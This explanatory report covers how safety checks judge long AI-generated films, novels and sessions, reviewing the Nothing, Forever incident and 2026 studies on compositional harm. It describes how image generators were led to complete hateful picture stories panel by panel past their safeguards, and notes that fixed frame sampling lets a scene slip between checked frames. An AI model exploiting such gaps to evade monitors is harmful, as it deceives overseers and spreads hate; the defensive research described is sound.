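# Evaluating the safety of long AI-generated films, stories, characters and worlds

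## Why hours of generated media are harder to judge than one clip

A long generated work is a film, series, novel, conversation or game session that is made largely by AI and takes a long time to experience, often hours. Most programs that check generated media for safety judge much smaller pieces, such as one image, one message or a few seconds of video. A feature film contains hundreds of such pieces, and checking each one separately is not enough to judge the film. A small chance of error on each piece becomes a large chance of at least one error across the whole film, and some harms do not appear in any single piece.

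An early public case was *Nothing, Forever*, an animated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* that the small studio Mismatch Media began streaming around the clock in December 2022 on Twitch, a live-video platform. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote the dialogue. On the night of 5 February 2023, the main version of GPT-3, Davinci, began to fail, and the makers switched to an older and weaker version, Curie, to keep the show on air. The lead character, Larry Feinberg, then suggested jokes about transgender people being mentally ill during a stand-up routine. Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days soon afterward, but had not confirmed that the routine was the reason when Vice published *AI-Generated 'Seinfeld' Show Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit*.

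Accounts differ on whether moderation failed that night or was missing. The makers first said, in a Discord statement reported by Vice, that OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but "were not successful with Curie", which implies that a filter was running and let the lines through. Leeman's *AI-Generated Seinfeld Banned From Twitch After Character Gets Transphobic* quotes another statement, in which the makers said they had "mistakenly believed" they were using OpenAI's moderation system. Kotaku printed both versions in one article. The Guardian's *AI-generated Seinfeld parody banned on Twitch over transphobic standup bit* (2023) blames incorrect use of the moderation systems, and 404 Media's *'This…Is Horrible'*, some months later, describes a fallback system with no content moderation. The missing filter looks more likely, because the makers promised to implement OpenAI's tool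 before going live again, which would make little sense if it was already running.

The show came back on 8 March 2023 with a newer model, added content moderation and what The Decoder's *24/7 AI Seinfeld show is back on Twitch* (2023) calls an audit view. The models are long obsolete, but the scale is still instructive. The stream had produced about 1,300 hours by the time it was suspended, and the offending passage took up well under a minute. Even the show's co-creator, Skyler Hartle, told 404 Media that there was "no true keeping up with it".

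Generated works with a beginning and an end have since reached feature length. *Steelay*, a 90-minute action film, opened in Korean cinemas in October 2026, and the 138-minute *Raphael* was due to follow on 25 November, according to *AI movies make leap from short clips to big screen* (Baek, 2026). By early December *Gods Don't Give Gifts* had reached an American cinema. CBS News headlined its report *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters*, although *Steelay* had already opened in Korea. Such films are assembled from short clips. The Korean-language report *15초를 90분으로…100% AI 제작 영화 '스틸레이' 공개* (박, 2026) describes *Steelay* as 90 minutes built from 15-second generations, which makes at least 360 pieces. Its makers discarded roughly 13,000 options in producing the final scenes, and people made the final cuts, according to Baek's review *'Steelay' opens new era for AI feature films* (2026).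 Nobody edited *Nothing, Forever* in this way, and it would be hard to do so for a show that never stops.

### Cutting, scoring and flagging

To apply tools built for clips to a long work, evaluators usually cut the work into clips and run a per-clip classifier, which labels each clip safe or unsafe without access to the rest. If any clip is flagged, the whole work is flagged.

Moderation API, a commercial service, applies the simplest form of this rule. According to the vendor's documentation, *Analyze videos*, it samples frames from a video and flags the video if it flags any of them. It rejects videos longer than ten minutes, so customers have to split longer ones. By default it analyses at most ten frames per video, so a two-hour film split into twelve segments yields at most 120 frames, or one per minute. Analysing one frame per second would cost sixty times as much.

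Research systems also limit how much video they process. *CLARA* (2026), a hateful-video detector that relates clips to one another, uses clips of about two seconds and keeps only the first 100 to limit memory use and computation. This limit affects fewer than one in ten videos in each of its test collections, because those videos are short. With a feature film, it would keep only the first three or four minutes.

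A classifier's recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Lowering the score at which it flags an item raises both. The review site Yelp (2024) describes this trade-off in its video checks. It wants high recall, but wrongful removals frustrate users, so staff look at the flagged videos and restore those removed by mistake.

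Now take a two-hour film, which is 7,200 seconds, or 720 clips of ten seconds each. Suppose that each clip has a 0.1% chance of containing a real violation. Then each clip has a 0.999 chance of being clean, and the chance that all of them are clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself 720 times. So

P(at least one violation) = 1 − 0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.51.

One bad clip in a thousand sounds like a respectable record for a video generator. It spoils about every second film.

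The classifier's own mistakes pile up faster. Suppose that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless clips. For a film with no violation in it at all,

P(at least one false flag) = 1 − 0.99⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.9993.

More than 99.9% of clean films get at least one flag, and the average is about seven. Almost every film is therefore flagged, which makes the verdict nearly worthless for telling safe films from unsafe ones. To wrongly flag only 5% of clean films, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.007% per clip, or one harmless clip in 14,000.

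A 1% false-positive rate is near the low end of the rates reported in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a video generator. Across six categories of content, the safety system caught between 95.1% and 99.7% of violating videos and wrongly blocked between about 0.9% and 5.4% of harmless ones. OpenAI measured this on single videos from prompts that testers had written to provoke violations, so many of the harmless videos were probably borderline, and the system might wrongly block fewer ordinary film scenes. Even at a rate of 0.9%, though, the formula gives over 99.8% of clean films at least one flag.

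Flags still help reviewers decide where to look. With a 0.1% violation rate, 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the two-hour film would collect about eight flags on average, fewer than one in ten of them correct. A reviewer can watch all eight clips in 80 seconds. Until someone has checked them, a flag on the film doesn't establish that it contains a violation.

Both formulas assume that clips are independent, so a violation or false flag in one clip has no bearing on the next. But clips from the same scene are often alike. A ten-second clip of a surgical operation usually sits next to another clip of the same operation, with the same lighting and the same blood, and a classifier that misjudges one will tend to misjudge both. Errors therefore cluster, and the same number of errors affects fewer films. In an extreme case, a film has 72 scenes of ten clips each, and all the clips in a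 scene share the same outcome. The share of clean films with a false flag then drops from 99.9% to just over half (1 − 0.99⁷²), and the share of films with a real violation drops from 51% to about 7%. Actual films lie somewhere between independence and this extreme. Genre matters too, since a war film offers many more occasions for both violations and false flags than a comedy about a wedding. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but even in the extreme case about half of all clean films are flagged.

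One could use a rule that flags films less readily. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) compared several ways to turn the scores of ten-second clips into one verdict on a video, including the mean, the maximum, a count and a fraction. The best rule on its validation data classified a video as AI-generated if at least 33% of the clips scored 0.6 or higher. That works for detecting the origin of music, which tends to leave traces in many clips of an upload. It would miss an atrocious scene confined to one clip, because one clip in 720 is only 0.14% of the film, and any threshold high enough to ignore seven false flags would also ignore a single correct one.

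### Four things that can go wrong

The harms discussed so far are isolated violations, the simplest kind of failure, in which a single clip is harmful by itself. For example, an AI-made family film about a lost dog might contain ten seconds of a gory car crash eighty minutes in. A per-clip classifier can catch this in principle, and its recall measures how often it does. Larry Feinberg's routine is another isolated violation. His lines were offensive even without the preceding 1,300 hours, so the show ran into the kind of problem that clip-level tools handle best.

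Compositional harm is a harmful meaning that arises from the combination or order of harmless clips. Imagine a film that cuts back and forth between an immigrant family carrying boxes into a house and termites spreading through a wooden beam. Neither shot breaks any rule. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, define the problem formally: every part of a video is harmless alone, yet some combination of two or more parts is harmful. A better per-clip classifier would not help, and their test with human viewers makes this plain. People who watched such videos whole judged 96.25% of them harmful, while a separate group who saw only the separate visual segments, in shuffled order, gave that answer 2.5% of the time. The second group wasn't careless. The segments really were harmless. (A longer clip may happen to contain both the family and the termites, so the result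 depends partly on where one cuts.)

Cumulative messaging is a slant or lesson that a work conveys through repetition, without stating it strongly enough in any one scene to be flagged. For example, an AI-made serial drama for children might have eighty short episodes, and in every one a child who tells a parent about a problem makes it worse, while a child who keeps quiet comes out fine. Each episode is an ordinary story on its own, but together they teach children not to ask for help. Judging each clip separately misses this by definition. Adding up scores across episodes could detect it if someone had trained the classifier to give each small instance a low score, but they would have to know beforehand which lesson to look for.

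Long sessions also leave time for drift, a gradual change in how an AI character or system behaves, and for escalation arcs, in which views or actions become more extreme by small steps. Suppose a player spends an evening in a generated world, an interactive environment that a model produces frame by frame in response to the player's actions. A companion character begins by commiserating over a lost match. An hour later it agrees that the rival team cheats, and in the fourth hour it proposes finding out where the rival captain lives. A classifier that checks each clip separately may well flag that proposal, but only four hours in, and as an isolated violation with no record of the steps that led to it. If the escalation stops just short of a violation, the classifier flags nothing.

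Better clip scores alone can't fix this. If the scenes of a film about a young man who slides into an extremist group are shown in reverse order, the result, allowing for some continuity errors, is a film about a man who finds his way out. The clips are the same, so their scores are the same, and so are the mean, the maximum, and the count and fraction above any threshold. Any rule that uses only those scores and ignores their order must produce the same verdict for both films. Telling them apart requires whole-work evaluation, which is any method of judging the complete work rather than its clips one by one.

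### Harmful content and changed people

It is easy to confuse whether content is harmful with whether it changes the people exposed to it, but the two questions need different evidence. To judge content, someone compares the work with a standard, such as a platform's rules or an age-rating guideline. The viewers in the study by Wang and colleagues did this when they said whether a video contained anything harmful, and OpenAI's figures for Sora 2 are also about content. To find an effect, researchers have to measure people, preferably before and after viewing, and compare them with others who watched something else.

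Judging a work's content doesn't establish how it will affect viewers. A child may watch all eighty episodes of the imaginary drama and still tell her parents everything, while a series that passes every content standard may shift its viewers' beliefs through repetition. This distinction matters more for long works than for clips. People object to ten seconds of gore in a family film on sight, regardless of its effect on viewers. The objection to the eighty episodes rests largely on the belief that children will absorb their lesson, which can't be confirmed by examining the episodes, however closely.

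*Nothing, Forever* had very different audiences within a year. According to The Decoder, about 10,000 people were watching at once shortly before the suspension. Months later, Hartle put the figure at 30 to 70 and told 404 Media that some people kept the show on while they slept. Larry's routine would have been equally offensive in front of any of these audiences, but its effect would have depended on who was listening. Twitch could suspend the channel without knowing who that was.

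## Videos and picture stories that are harmful only as a sequence

Elvira Bauer's *Trust No Fox on the Green Heath and No Jew on His Oath*, a Nazi picture book for children from 1936, contains two pictures of the same three people. In the first, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the second, set later, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. The accusation that he ruined his clients comes from the sequence, since neither picture shows a crime.

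*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the pair as a forerunner of what AI image generators can now produce quickly and cheaply. This study of picture stories and Wang and colleagues' study of short videos both test whether AI models notice compositional harm. The items in both studies are tiny compared with a feature film, so it is possible to test thousands of them and see where detection fails.

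### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Wang and colleagues call the property distributed implicit harm. Their definition uses a yes-or-no judgment S, with S(X) = 1 if X is harmful and S(X) = 0 if it isn't. Cut a video into parts V₁, V₂, …, Vₖ. The video has distributed implicit harm if two conditions hold:

S(Vᵢ) = 0 for every part Vᵢ, and

S(Comp(Vᵢ, Vⱼ, …)) = 1 for at least one selection of two or more parts,

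where Comp stands for joining the selected parts back together. Bauer's pair has only two parts, so there is only one selection to consider.

The study splits videos in two ways. The first is by time, into successive stretches of picture, and the harm then lies in an analogy, a contrast, a developing story or a hint at something off screen. The second separates the sound from the picture. For example, footage of a crowded school playground might be paired with the soundtrack of a pest-control advertisement. Each would be harmless alone, but together they liken the children to vermin. The definition would also work for splitting by speaker or subtitle track, which the researchers leave for later.

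Under this definition, a long work can count as harmful because of one harmful selection, even if the work as a whole is not harmful. For example, a two-hour documentary might replay a propaganda sequence in full and then spend an hour critiquing it. The documentary meets the definition because the sequence is a harmful combination of harmless shots, but few people would call the documentary harmful. The difference hardly matters in a short video, where the harmful combination usually fills the whole video. In a film, someone would still have to judge in context the passages found by a detector built on this definition.

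### How the researchers built the test

These videos are hard to collect because searching for keywords or offensive images will not find them. Wang and colleagues therefore generated most of theirs with a team of AI agents. One agent proposed a scenario, a second sent back any part that was harmful by itself, and a third checked that the whole conveyed the intended harm. Other agents wrote the instructions for the video generators and an explanation of how the harmful meaning arises. People then reviewed every video and explanation, and discarded 4.75% of them.

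This left 9,725 short videos, 6,742 for the cut by time and 2,983 for the cut between sound and picture. They span eight categories, including discrimination, violence and misinformation. The agents made some harmless videos on the same sensitive themes, so that a model can't score well by flagging every video on a delicate subject. The researchers also collected 178 harmful and 122 harmless videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram to see whether the results carried over to videos that people had posted.

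The test with human viewers involved 20 people and 144 videos. As described above, viewers judged about 96% of the generated videos cut by time to be harmful when they saw them whole, and 2.5% when they saw the shuffled parts. The figures were 98.13% and 4.38% for the sound-and-picture videos, and 93.75% and 6.25% for the videos from social media. Viewers who saw harmless videos whole called them harmful at most 6.25% of the time.

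These figures show that the test videos have the intended property, but they don't measure how often ordinary viewers would notice it. Reviewers had already removed the unclear cases, and the viewers knew what to look for because they were asked whether the video contained any harmful content.

### What the models missed

Wang and colleagues then tested 38 multimodal models, which take in images, video or sound as well as text. Each model judged the videos once with a general moderation instruction and once with a written policy that defined the harmful categories. No model judged even 45% of the harmful videos correctly, with or without the policy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the videos cut by time, with 44.3%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 38.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only 14.5%. All three correctly judged at least 99% of the harmless videos safe, so their errors leaned heavily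 towards calling harmful videos safe.

A judge model, which is an AI model that scores another system's output, read each answer and accepted it only if both the verdict and the reasoning were correct. A model that flagged the film of the immigrant family and the termites because it shows damage to a building would get no credit, even though the verdict is right. This rule keeps lucky guesses out of the score, but it makes the percentages lower than recall as a moderator would count it. The scores also depend heavily on the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which was one of the models tested. It graded its own answers and had the highest score in the results table for sound-and-picture videos, 38.9%.

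*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) counted only the verdict and reported far higher numbers. It gave models sets of still images that are each harmless on their own, such as scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested in both studies. The first three rows of the table come from the videos cut by time, and the last comes from the still images.

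| Test | GPT-5.4: harmful found | GPT-5.4: harmless passed | Gemini 3.1 Pro: harmful found | Gemini 3.1 Pro: harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated videos, general instruction | 11.2% | 100% | 17.9% | 97.1% |
| Generated videos, with policy | 14.5% | 100% | 44.3% | 99.0% |
| Videos from social media, with policy | 18.8% | 99.2% | 35.2% | 98.4% |
| Sets of still images, verdict only | 75.6% | 93.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

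The scoring rule can't explain the whole difference, because the models also called many more harmless items harmful in the last row. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most, wrongly flagging about a third of the harmless sets while finding 94.1% of the harmful ones. The material also differs, and a few stills side by side may be easier to connect than the segments of a video. Lv and colleagues had also used these three models to help check and label their images. Two people reviewed every set, but the selection may still favour cases that the models recognise.

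GPT-5.4 misses either a quarter of compositional harm or more than four fifths, depending on the test. The more relevant figure depends on what happens after the flag. If a person is going to watch a ten-second video anyway, a correct flag is enough, even with a bad explanation. The explanation matters much more in a two-hour film, because the reviewer needs to know which two scenes to compare.

### Seeing the parts and joining them

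A model could fail these tests because its input left out the relevant part. Multimodal models often receive a video as a limited number of still frames, so in a long film a whole scene can fall between two frames. Wang and colleagues checked for this problem in their short videos by giving three models between 2 and 64 evenly spaced frames per video. Accuracy rose steeply up to 8 frames, but between 8 and 64 frames it changed by at most 1.7 percentage points for any of the three. Increasing the resolution beyond 480 lines didn't help either.

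They conclude that the models receive enough frames but fail to combine the information in them. The frame test supports only the first part of this conclusion. It rules out missing frames as the main cause of failure, at least in short videos, but a model given every frame may still fail to connect them, or may connect them and not classify the result as a violation.

Gemini's scores suggest that both happen. It found 3.9% of the harmful political videos with only the general instruction and 54.0% with the policy. The policy provides definitions but nothing that would help a model relate one shot to another, so for about half of the political videos, Gemini could work out the meaning once it knew what counted as harmful. On videos about risky activities, the policy raised its detection rate only from 48.8% to 59.9%. GPT-5.4 gained about three points overall from the policy, so missing definitions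 can't have been its main problem.

The researchers also found direct evidence for their explanation. They wrote a prompt that told models to list the parts, work out how the parts relate, and only then judge the whole. All four models they tested improved, and the weaker ones improved more.

*HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) separates the skills more cleanly, with three multiple-choice questions about each of 1,379 harmful videos, most of them in English or Chinese. One question concerns observable evidence, such as a slogan on the screen or a visible assault. Another concerns the meaning the clip conveys by itself, for instance through mocking narration or editing. The third requires knowledge from outside the clip, such as what a gesture means in a particular community.

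Human annotators scored between 96% and 99% on all three levels, but they knew the benchmark's rules and so were better prepared than ordinary viewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.0% on observable evidence, 84.6% on the clip's own meaning and 65.8% on questions that need outside knowledge. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored within three points of it at every level. Guessing would give about 25%.

Understanding the film about the family and the termites requires both of the harder levels. A viewer has to see that the film compares the two sets of shots and know that racists have long described immigrants as vermin. When a model misses such a video in the test by Wang and colleagues, it may have failed to connect the shots or may lack the background knowledge.

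Models pick the right meaning of a clip more than four times in five when Wu and colleagues ask for it, but the same kind of model rarely flags harm unprompted. The two results come from different videos, and a multiple-choice question about harm reveals that there is some to find. *HarmVideoBench* also can't measure false alarms, because all its videos are harmful. Still, the contrast fits with the effect of the policy on Gemini. Models probably miss some harm because they aren't checking for it, rather than because they don't understand the video.

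### Training helps

If models mostly fail to look, it should be possible to teach them to look. Wang and colleagues trained five sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate the written explanations of how each video's harm arises. They then produced their own answers and were rewarded for good ones. Half of the reward depended on the reasoning, 30% on the verdict, 15% on naming the right category and 5% on the format.

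Accuracy on harmful videos rose by more than 60 percentage points for the strongest models, and accuracy on harmless videos held steady. The smallest models improved in the imitation stage but gained little from the rewards. Accuracy also rose sharply on videos from social media, which nobody had used for training. This suggests that the models did not just learn the habits of the agents that made both the training videos and the other test videos.

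Lv and colleagues had a similar result with still images. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 2,300 image sets, half of them harmful, with short explanations that name the important objects and how they relate. Training raised the model's recall from 45.0% to 92.0%, and the trained model wrongly flagged just under 10% of harmless sets. In some of its remaining mistakes, it combined suspicious-looking but innocent pictures into crimes that weren't there. GPT-5.4 also did this with images of collectibles, cash and handwritten notes, which it interpreted as an illegal deal and human reviewers interpreted as hobbyists trading.

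Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,110 short videos from platforms including Douyin, Bilibili and Instagram for *Beyond the Explicit*. Their category for implicit harm covers videos that present bad values as normal. In one example, the text, sound and pictures together make a partner's pregnancy look like a good reason to leave. An unmodified Qwen model identified 27 of the category's 172 test videos (16%). The researchers then added descriptions of the speakers' tone of voice and of background sounds, and had the model screen broadly before checking for a specific category. This version identified 73 (42%), with only three more false alarms.

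That is a real improvement, but it still leaves more than half undetected. Li and colleagues didn't check that each part of these videos was harmless alone, as distributed implicit harm requires, so the model may have missed some of them because it failed to understand a single sentence or image.

### Hateful stories, one picture at a time

Recent image generators can keep characters and settings consistent over several requests in one chat, which makes them useful for comics, including ones like Bauer's. Leng and colleagues wanted to know how often the safeguards in these systems stop a hateful story when each picture in it looks ordinary.

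The researchers started from 4,151 public posts on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan, from two weeks in March 2026. Two annotators kept a post only if both agreed that it told a story in at least two steps and that the story as a whole demeaned or endangered a group. Of the 64 that passed, the researchers dropped nine that sexualised minors and turned the other 55 into picture stories of two to five panels. Most of these stories target Black, East Asian or Jewish people. Each story had versions in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, making 330 configurations. The researchers ran each configuration three times on each of five image models from Google and OpenAI, for a total of 4,950 sessions.

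The models produced every panel in 4,717 sessions (95%). Human annotators judged that most of the finished stories conveyed the hateful meaning, from 80.4% for Gemini 2.5 Image to 99.0% for GPT Image 2.

Gemini 2.5 Image seemed safer because it was worse at drawing Chinese text, not because it had better safeguards. In English, 96.9% of its finished stories were hateful, about the same as for the other models. In Chinese the figure was 64.3%, because the model often garbled the writing on signs and in speech bubbles, and a story may mean nothing without its last line. GPT Image 1.5 seemed safer for the same reason. The newer models write Chinese properly and complete the hateful stories in both languages.

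### Reading the session or only the pictures

For the detection tests, Leng and colleagues used 969 of the hateful stories and made 990 harmless counterparts. Each counterpart keeps the setting, most of the characters and the number of panels, and changes only what makes the story hateful. A detector therefore can't succeed by reacting to the presence of, say, Black children or a news studio.

| Method | What it reads | Recall | False-positive rate |
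|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | All panels joined into one image | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | All panels joined into one image | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q16 | All panels joined into one image | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | All panels joined into one image | 51.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, immediate verdict | All panels joined into one image | 66.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, description before verdict | All panels joined into one image | 80.2% | 0.3% |
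| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | Separate panels in order | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Session monitor | User's first picture and all requests so far | 92.6% | 0% |
| Session monitor | All requests so far | 97.3% | 1.8% |

The three weakest methods are dedicated safety tools, built mainly for single images, while Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite are small general-purpose models. Joining the panels into one image gave the safety tools the whole story at once, but they still missed most of the harm. They might also have missed the same harm in a single picture. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested three moderation systems, including OpenAI's, on stereotypes in single AI-generated images, and all three ranked harmful images no better than chance. OpenAI's tool has no specific category for stereotypes, so its 7.3% recall on the picture stories can't be attributed entirely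 to a failure to follow a sequence.

When Gemini Flash-Lite had to describe the story in words before judging it, its recall rose from 66.7% to 80.2% and it raised fewer false alarms. The only drawback was a longer answer. The prompt that asked models to relate the parts of a video before judging them had a similar effect.

Training on 200 hateful and 200 harmless examples raised the small Qwen model's recall from 25.9% to 78.9%. Some of the test stories were new versions of stories in the training set, so the researchers also scored the model on only the 25 base stories it had not been trained on. Its recall on those was 76.7%, with a false alarm rate of 7.1%.

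The session monitor checks each request for a new panel before the image is generated. It reads the request together with all the earlier ones, and if they add up to a hateful story, it blocks the request and ends the session. This monitor, too, uses Gemini Flash-Lite. In the test with requests only, the monitor stopped 107 of 110 hateful stories and interrupted 2 of 110 harmless ones.

That test used only 220 text sequences, so its 97.3% recall isn't directly comparable with the results on finished pictures. The version that also receives a first picture from the user is a fairer comparison, because it covers the same 969 hateful and 990 harmless stories. It caught 92.6% of the hateful stories, while the best method that sees only the finished panels caught 80.2%. The requests describe who is in each scene and include the text of the speech bubbles, whereas a detector that sees only pictures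 has to work this out.

Only the company that runs the generator has the requests. A social network that receives the finished comic has just the pictures, so its check will have lower recall. Leng and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of check.

Over a long session the monitor's false alarms would pile up, as they do over the clips of a film. Take the 1.82% false-positive rate and suppose that it applies to sessions of four requests. A user who makes 200 requests for a long comic then has the equivalent of fifty such sessions, and if the errors were independent,

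P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − 0.9818⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The real figure is probably lower, because the monitor rereads the same history at each step and tends to keep classifying a harmless beginning as harmless. But even half that rate would frustrate many comic artists, since each false alarm ends the session. The monitor's workload also grows faster than the story. If it rereads every request at each step and can't store its earlier work, it processes 15 requests over a five-panel story and 20,100 over a 200-panel story.

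### From five panels to a film

None of these results come from the newest models. The most recent closed models in these harm tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, and only Wu and colleagues included them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 appear in *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of people working with AI agents, but its videos are unrelated to harm. Neither model takes video directly, so the researchers gave them evenly spaced frames. The frame test suggests that this should not hurt performance much on short videos. Newer models may well do better on compositional harm, and the gains from training suggest that a company could deliberately produce much of that improvement. The low scores are best read as describing the models available in spring 2026.

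Nobody knows how common such material is. Wang and colleagues generated most of their videos to be harmful only as a sequence and chose the rest because they already were. Leng's team found hateful stories in about 1.5% of the posts they read, but those were written posts on a forum notorious for hate. The collection by Li and colleagues can't show how common the material is either, because they searched for harmful videos by keyword and then adjusted the proportions of the categories.

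We can't tell how far to trust a flag without knowing how common hateful sessions are. Half of the sessions in Leng's monitor test were hateful, so nearly all of the flags were correct. If one session in a thousand were hateful, then in 100,000 sessions the monitor would stop about 97 of the 100 hateful ones and interrupt about 1,800 harmless ones. Only one flag in twenty would be correct. The method that describes finished pictures before judging them has a false-positive rate of 0.3%, so about one in five of its flags would be correct, but it would miss more of the hateful stories.

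In all of these tests the harmful combination makes up most of the item, whereas a long film gives the model much more to sift through. A two-hour film cut into 720 ten-second clips has 258,840 pairs of clips and about 62 million groups of three. A detector that compared every pair and wrongly linked one in 10,000 would produce about 26 false accusations per film, similar to GPT-5.4's mistaking the collectors for criminals. The two shots that matter may also be an hour apart, and none of these studies tested whether a model can connect them at that distance.

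The session monitor is the best method in either of the main studies, but it works only if the whole work is assembled in one place where it can be monitored. People decided the order of the shots in *Steelay* at an editing desk, outside the video generator, and order can turn harmless pictures into an accusation. A monitor inside the generator would have had access to thousands of requests for shots, most of which were never used, but not to the order of the shots in the finished work.

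## Models that read a whole novel or watch a whole film

To judge the order of a film's shots, an evaluator needs the finished film. A novel that a model wrote one chapter at a time also has to be evaluated as a whole. Length makes this difficult for a model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and can take in only a limited number at once, called its context window. Video frames also take up space in this window.

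Evaluators can put the whole work in a model's context window, judge it in chunks and merge the results, or search it for relevant passages. A hypothetical AI-generated novel for teenagers, about the twins Mara and Jonas, illustrates what each method loses. In chapter 2, a nurse vaccinates the children at their school, including Mara, but Jonas misses his injection because he is hiding in a boathouse. In chapter 15, Mara, now nineteen, begins to lose the feeling in her hands, and no doctor can explain why. In the final chapter, chapter 30, Jonas comes home from Mara's funeral, learns that the nurse will visit his daughter's school in the morning, and takes the girl fishing instead. No sentence in the book blames the vaccine for Mara's death, but a reader who remembers chapter 2 will take the story's point to be that the vaccine killed her.

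### Three ways to judge thirty chapters

With the full-context method, the evaluator gives the model all thirty chapters and a written policy, and asks it to judge the book against the policy. The model sees everything a human reader would. But the scenes that matter fill only a few pages, and the model has to connect them across hundreds of pages about school, boats and first love. If it fails to, it may confidently answer "safe", with no sign that anything went wrong.

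In the chunk-and-merge method, the model summarises one chapter at a time and then judges the book from the thirty summaries. This needs only a small context window, but the model has to choose what to keep from chapter 2 before it has read the chapters that show what matters. "The twins start at a new school, and Jonas hides in a boathouse" is a good summary, but it leaves out the injection, and the later summaries can't restore it.

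Some systems instead keep a single running summary and update it at every step. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared one of these, MAGE, with their own system on records of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. As the inputs grew longer, MAGE's score on a safety benchmark fell from 78% to 55%, while their system's score fell from 79% to 76%. Their system also condenses the record, but it gives the judging model the original text as well. Hong and colleagues suspect that a running memory overwrites weak early clues, and Jonas's missed injection is a clue of this kind.

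With search, the evaluator writes a query, a program returns the passages that match it best, and the model judges only those. A query about vaccines would find chapter 2 and perhaps chapter 30, but probably not chapter 15, which never mentions them. A model that can search repeatedly might do better by following Mara's name from the school to the hospital, but someone still has to think of searching for vaccines first.

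Search can also lead an evaluator to condemn a novel wrongly. Suppose that in chapter 22 a doctor traces Mara's illness to solvents in the printworks where she had a summer job. That would make the novel a story about a man who draws the wrong conclusion from his sister's death. An evaluator who retrieves chapters 2, 15 and 30 but not 22 will miss this and condemn the novel.

### What doesn't fit in the window

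Many of the small models built for safety checks can't use the full-context method because their context windows are too short. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, has a window of 8,192 tokens. In *AgentDoG* (2026), a study of safety checks for AI agents, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wanted one verdict on the complete record of each task, but the records were too long for ShieldGemma. The researchers instead had the model score each turn separately and marked the whole record unsafe if it flagged any turn. Film checkers apply the same rule to clips, and it misses the same things in both cases.

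Novels are much longer than these records. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) uses 67 books, nearly all recent fiction, with an average length of 127,324 tokens. That is about 15.5 times ShieldGemma's window, and the longest book would fill it 41 times. If the story of Mara and Jonas had the average length and equal chapters, the window would hold just under two chapters, with no room for a policy, so chapters 2 and 15 could not fit in it together.

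A bigger context window wouldn't solve the problem by itself. *AgentDoG* reprints the standard instructions for two other safety models, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. Both sets of instructions call for a verdict on only the last message in a conversation. If such a model received the novel as thirty messages, one per chapter, it would give a verdict on only chapter 30.

For video, evaluators often save space by keeping a fixed number of still frames. *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a benchmark of video understanding, gives 64 and 512 frames as examples of its input settings. Spread 64 frames evenly over a two-hour film, and the gap between them is

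7,200 seconds / 64 = 112.5 seconds.

A scene shorter than the gap contains one frame or none. If it is equally likely to begin at any moment, the chance that it contains a frame is its length divided by the gap. For a 30-second scene,

P(caught) = 30 / 112.5 ≈ 0.27.

The model gets no frame from nearly three in four such scenes. If a film's message depends on three such scenes at unrelated points, the chance that the model gets a frame from all three is (30 / 112.5)³ ≈ 0.019, or about one film in fifty.

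Sampling a two-hour film at even intervals takes 240 frames to guarantee one from every 30-second scene, and 512 frames would narrow the gaps to 14 seconds. More frames barely helped on the short videos that Wang and colleagues tested, but in a film they can bring in whole scenes that were missing. One still per scene may not be enough, since it might show a boy in a boathouse without showing that he is hiding from a nurse. If the frames are always taken at the same times, anyone who knows the spacing can put a scene between two of them. Starting at a random second makes that harder.

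### How well models follow a novel

Researchers first tested long context windows by hiding an out-of-place sentence in a long text and having the model find it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could do this without error in a text of 128,000 tokens, but this was little evidence that it could follow a plot.

In 2024, Karpinska and colleagues introduced a harder test called NoCha, for "novel challenge". They asked people who had read recent novels to write 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differ as little as possible. The model receives the whole book with one claim at a time and gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. One pair on the NoCha website is about a "reagents key" in the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that an expert fails to work out what kind of portal the key opens, and the false one is that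 she succeeds. She fails because the "key" is actually the cure for a poison.

OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, getting 55.8% of the pairs right. Other readers of the same books checked 152 single claims and agreed with the original label on 148 (97.4%). GPT-4o judged about 77% of single claims correctly, roughly 20 percentage points below those readers.

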